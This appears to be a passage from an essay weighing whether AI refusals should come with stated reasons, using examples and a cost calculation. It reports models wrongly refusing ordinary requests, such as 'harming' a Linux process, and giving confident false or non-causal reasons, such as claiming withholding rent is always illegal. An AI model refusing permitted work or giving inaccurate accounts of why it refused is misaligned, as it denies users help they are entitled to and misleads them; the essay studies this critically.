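A supporter of explained objection can reply that a stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the refusal. "That would reveal a private person's phone number" is a claim about the request, and the user can judge it without knowing how the model works. If the claim is false, the refusal is probably a mistake. The user who was told it was wrong to harm a Linux process could see at once that the model had misunderstood, which a bare refusal would have hidden.

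Users can check a suspicious rule against OpenAI's Model Spec, but they can seldom tell from one conversation that a stated reason played no part in the refusal. A developer with thousands of explained refusals can search for cases where the model gave a reason for refusing one request, then helped with another to which the same reason applied.

A defender of brevity can reply that a confident false reason may do more harm than no reason. A tenant who reads that withholding rent is always illegal may give up a legal right, while one who reads "I can't help with that" may ask a lawyer. A reason that didn't cause the refusal can also waste a user's time, because the user can change what the model objected to and still be refused. False reasons can also be persuasive. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had been wrongly refused by a chatbot thought the refusal was more appropriate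 when it came with a reason.

How often reasons mislead therefore matters. Suppose 100 honest users each receive a reason, and a good reason saves five minutes while a misleading one wastes an hour. If seven reasons are misleading, the good ones save 465 minutes and the bad ones waste 420, so explaining is barely worthwhile. If eight are misleading, explaining wastes more time than it saves. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, leading models' explanations misled every predictor roughly seven per cent of the time, but nobody has measured the rate for refusals.

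A stated reason is most likely to mislead when it makes claims about law or medicine that the user can't easily check, and much less likely to when it only names a plain consequence of the request. Giving no reason can also mislead, because a tenant who gets no explanation may assume that their plan is illegal and give it up.
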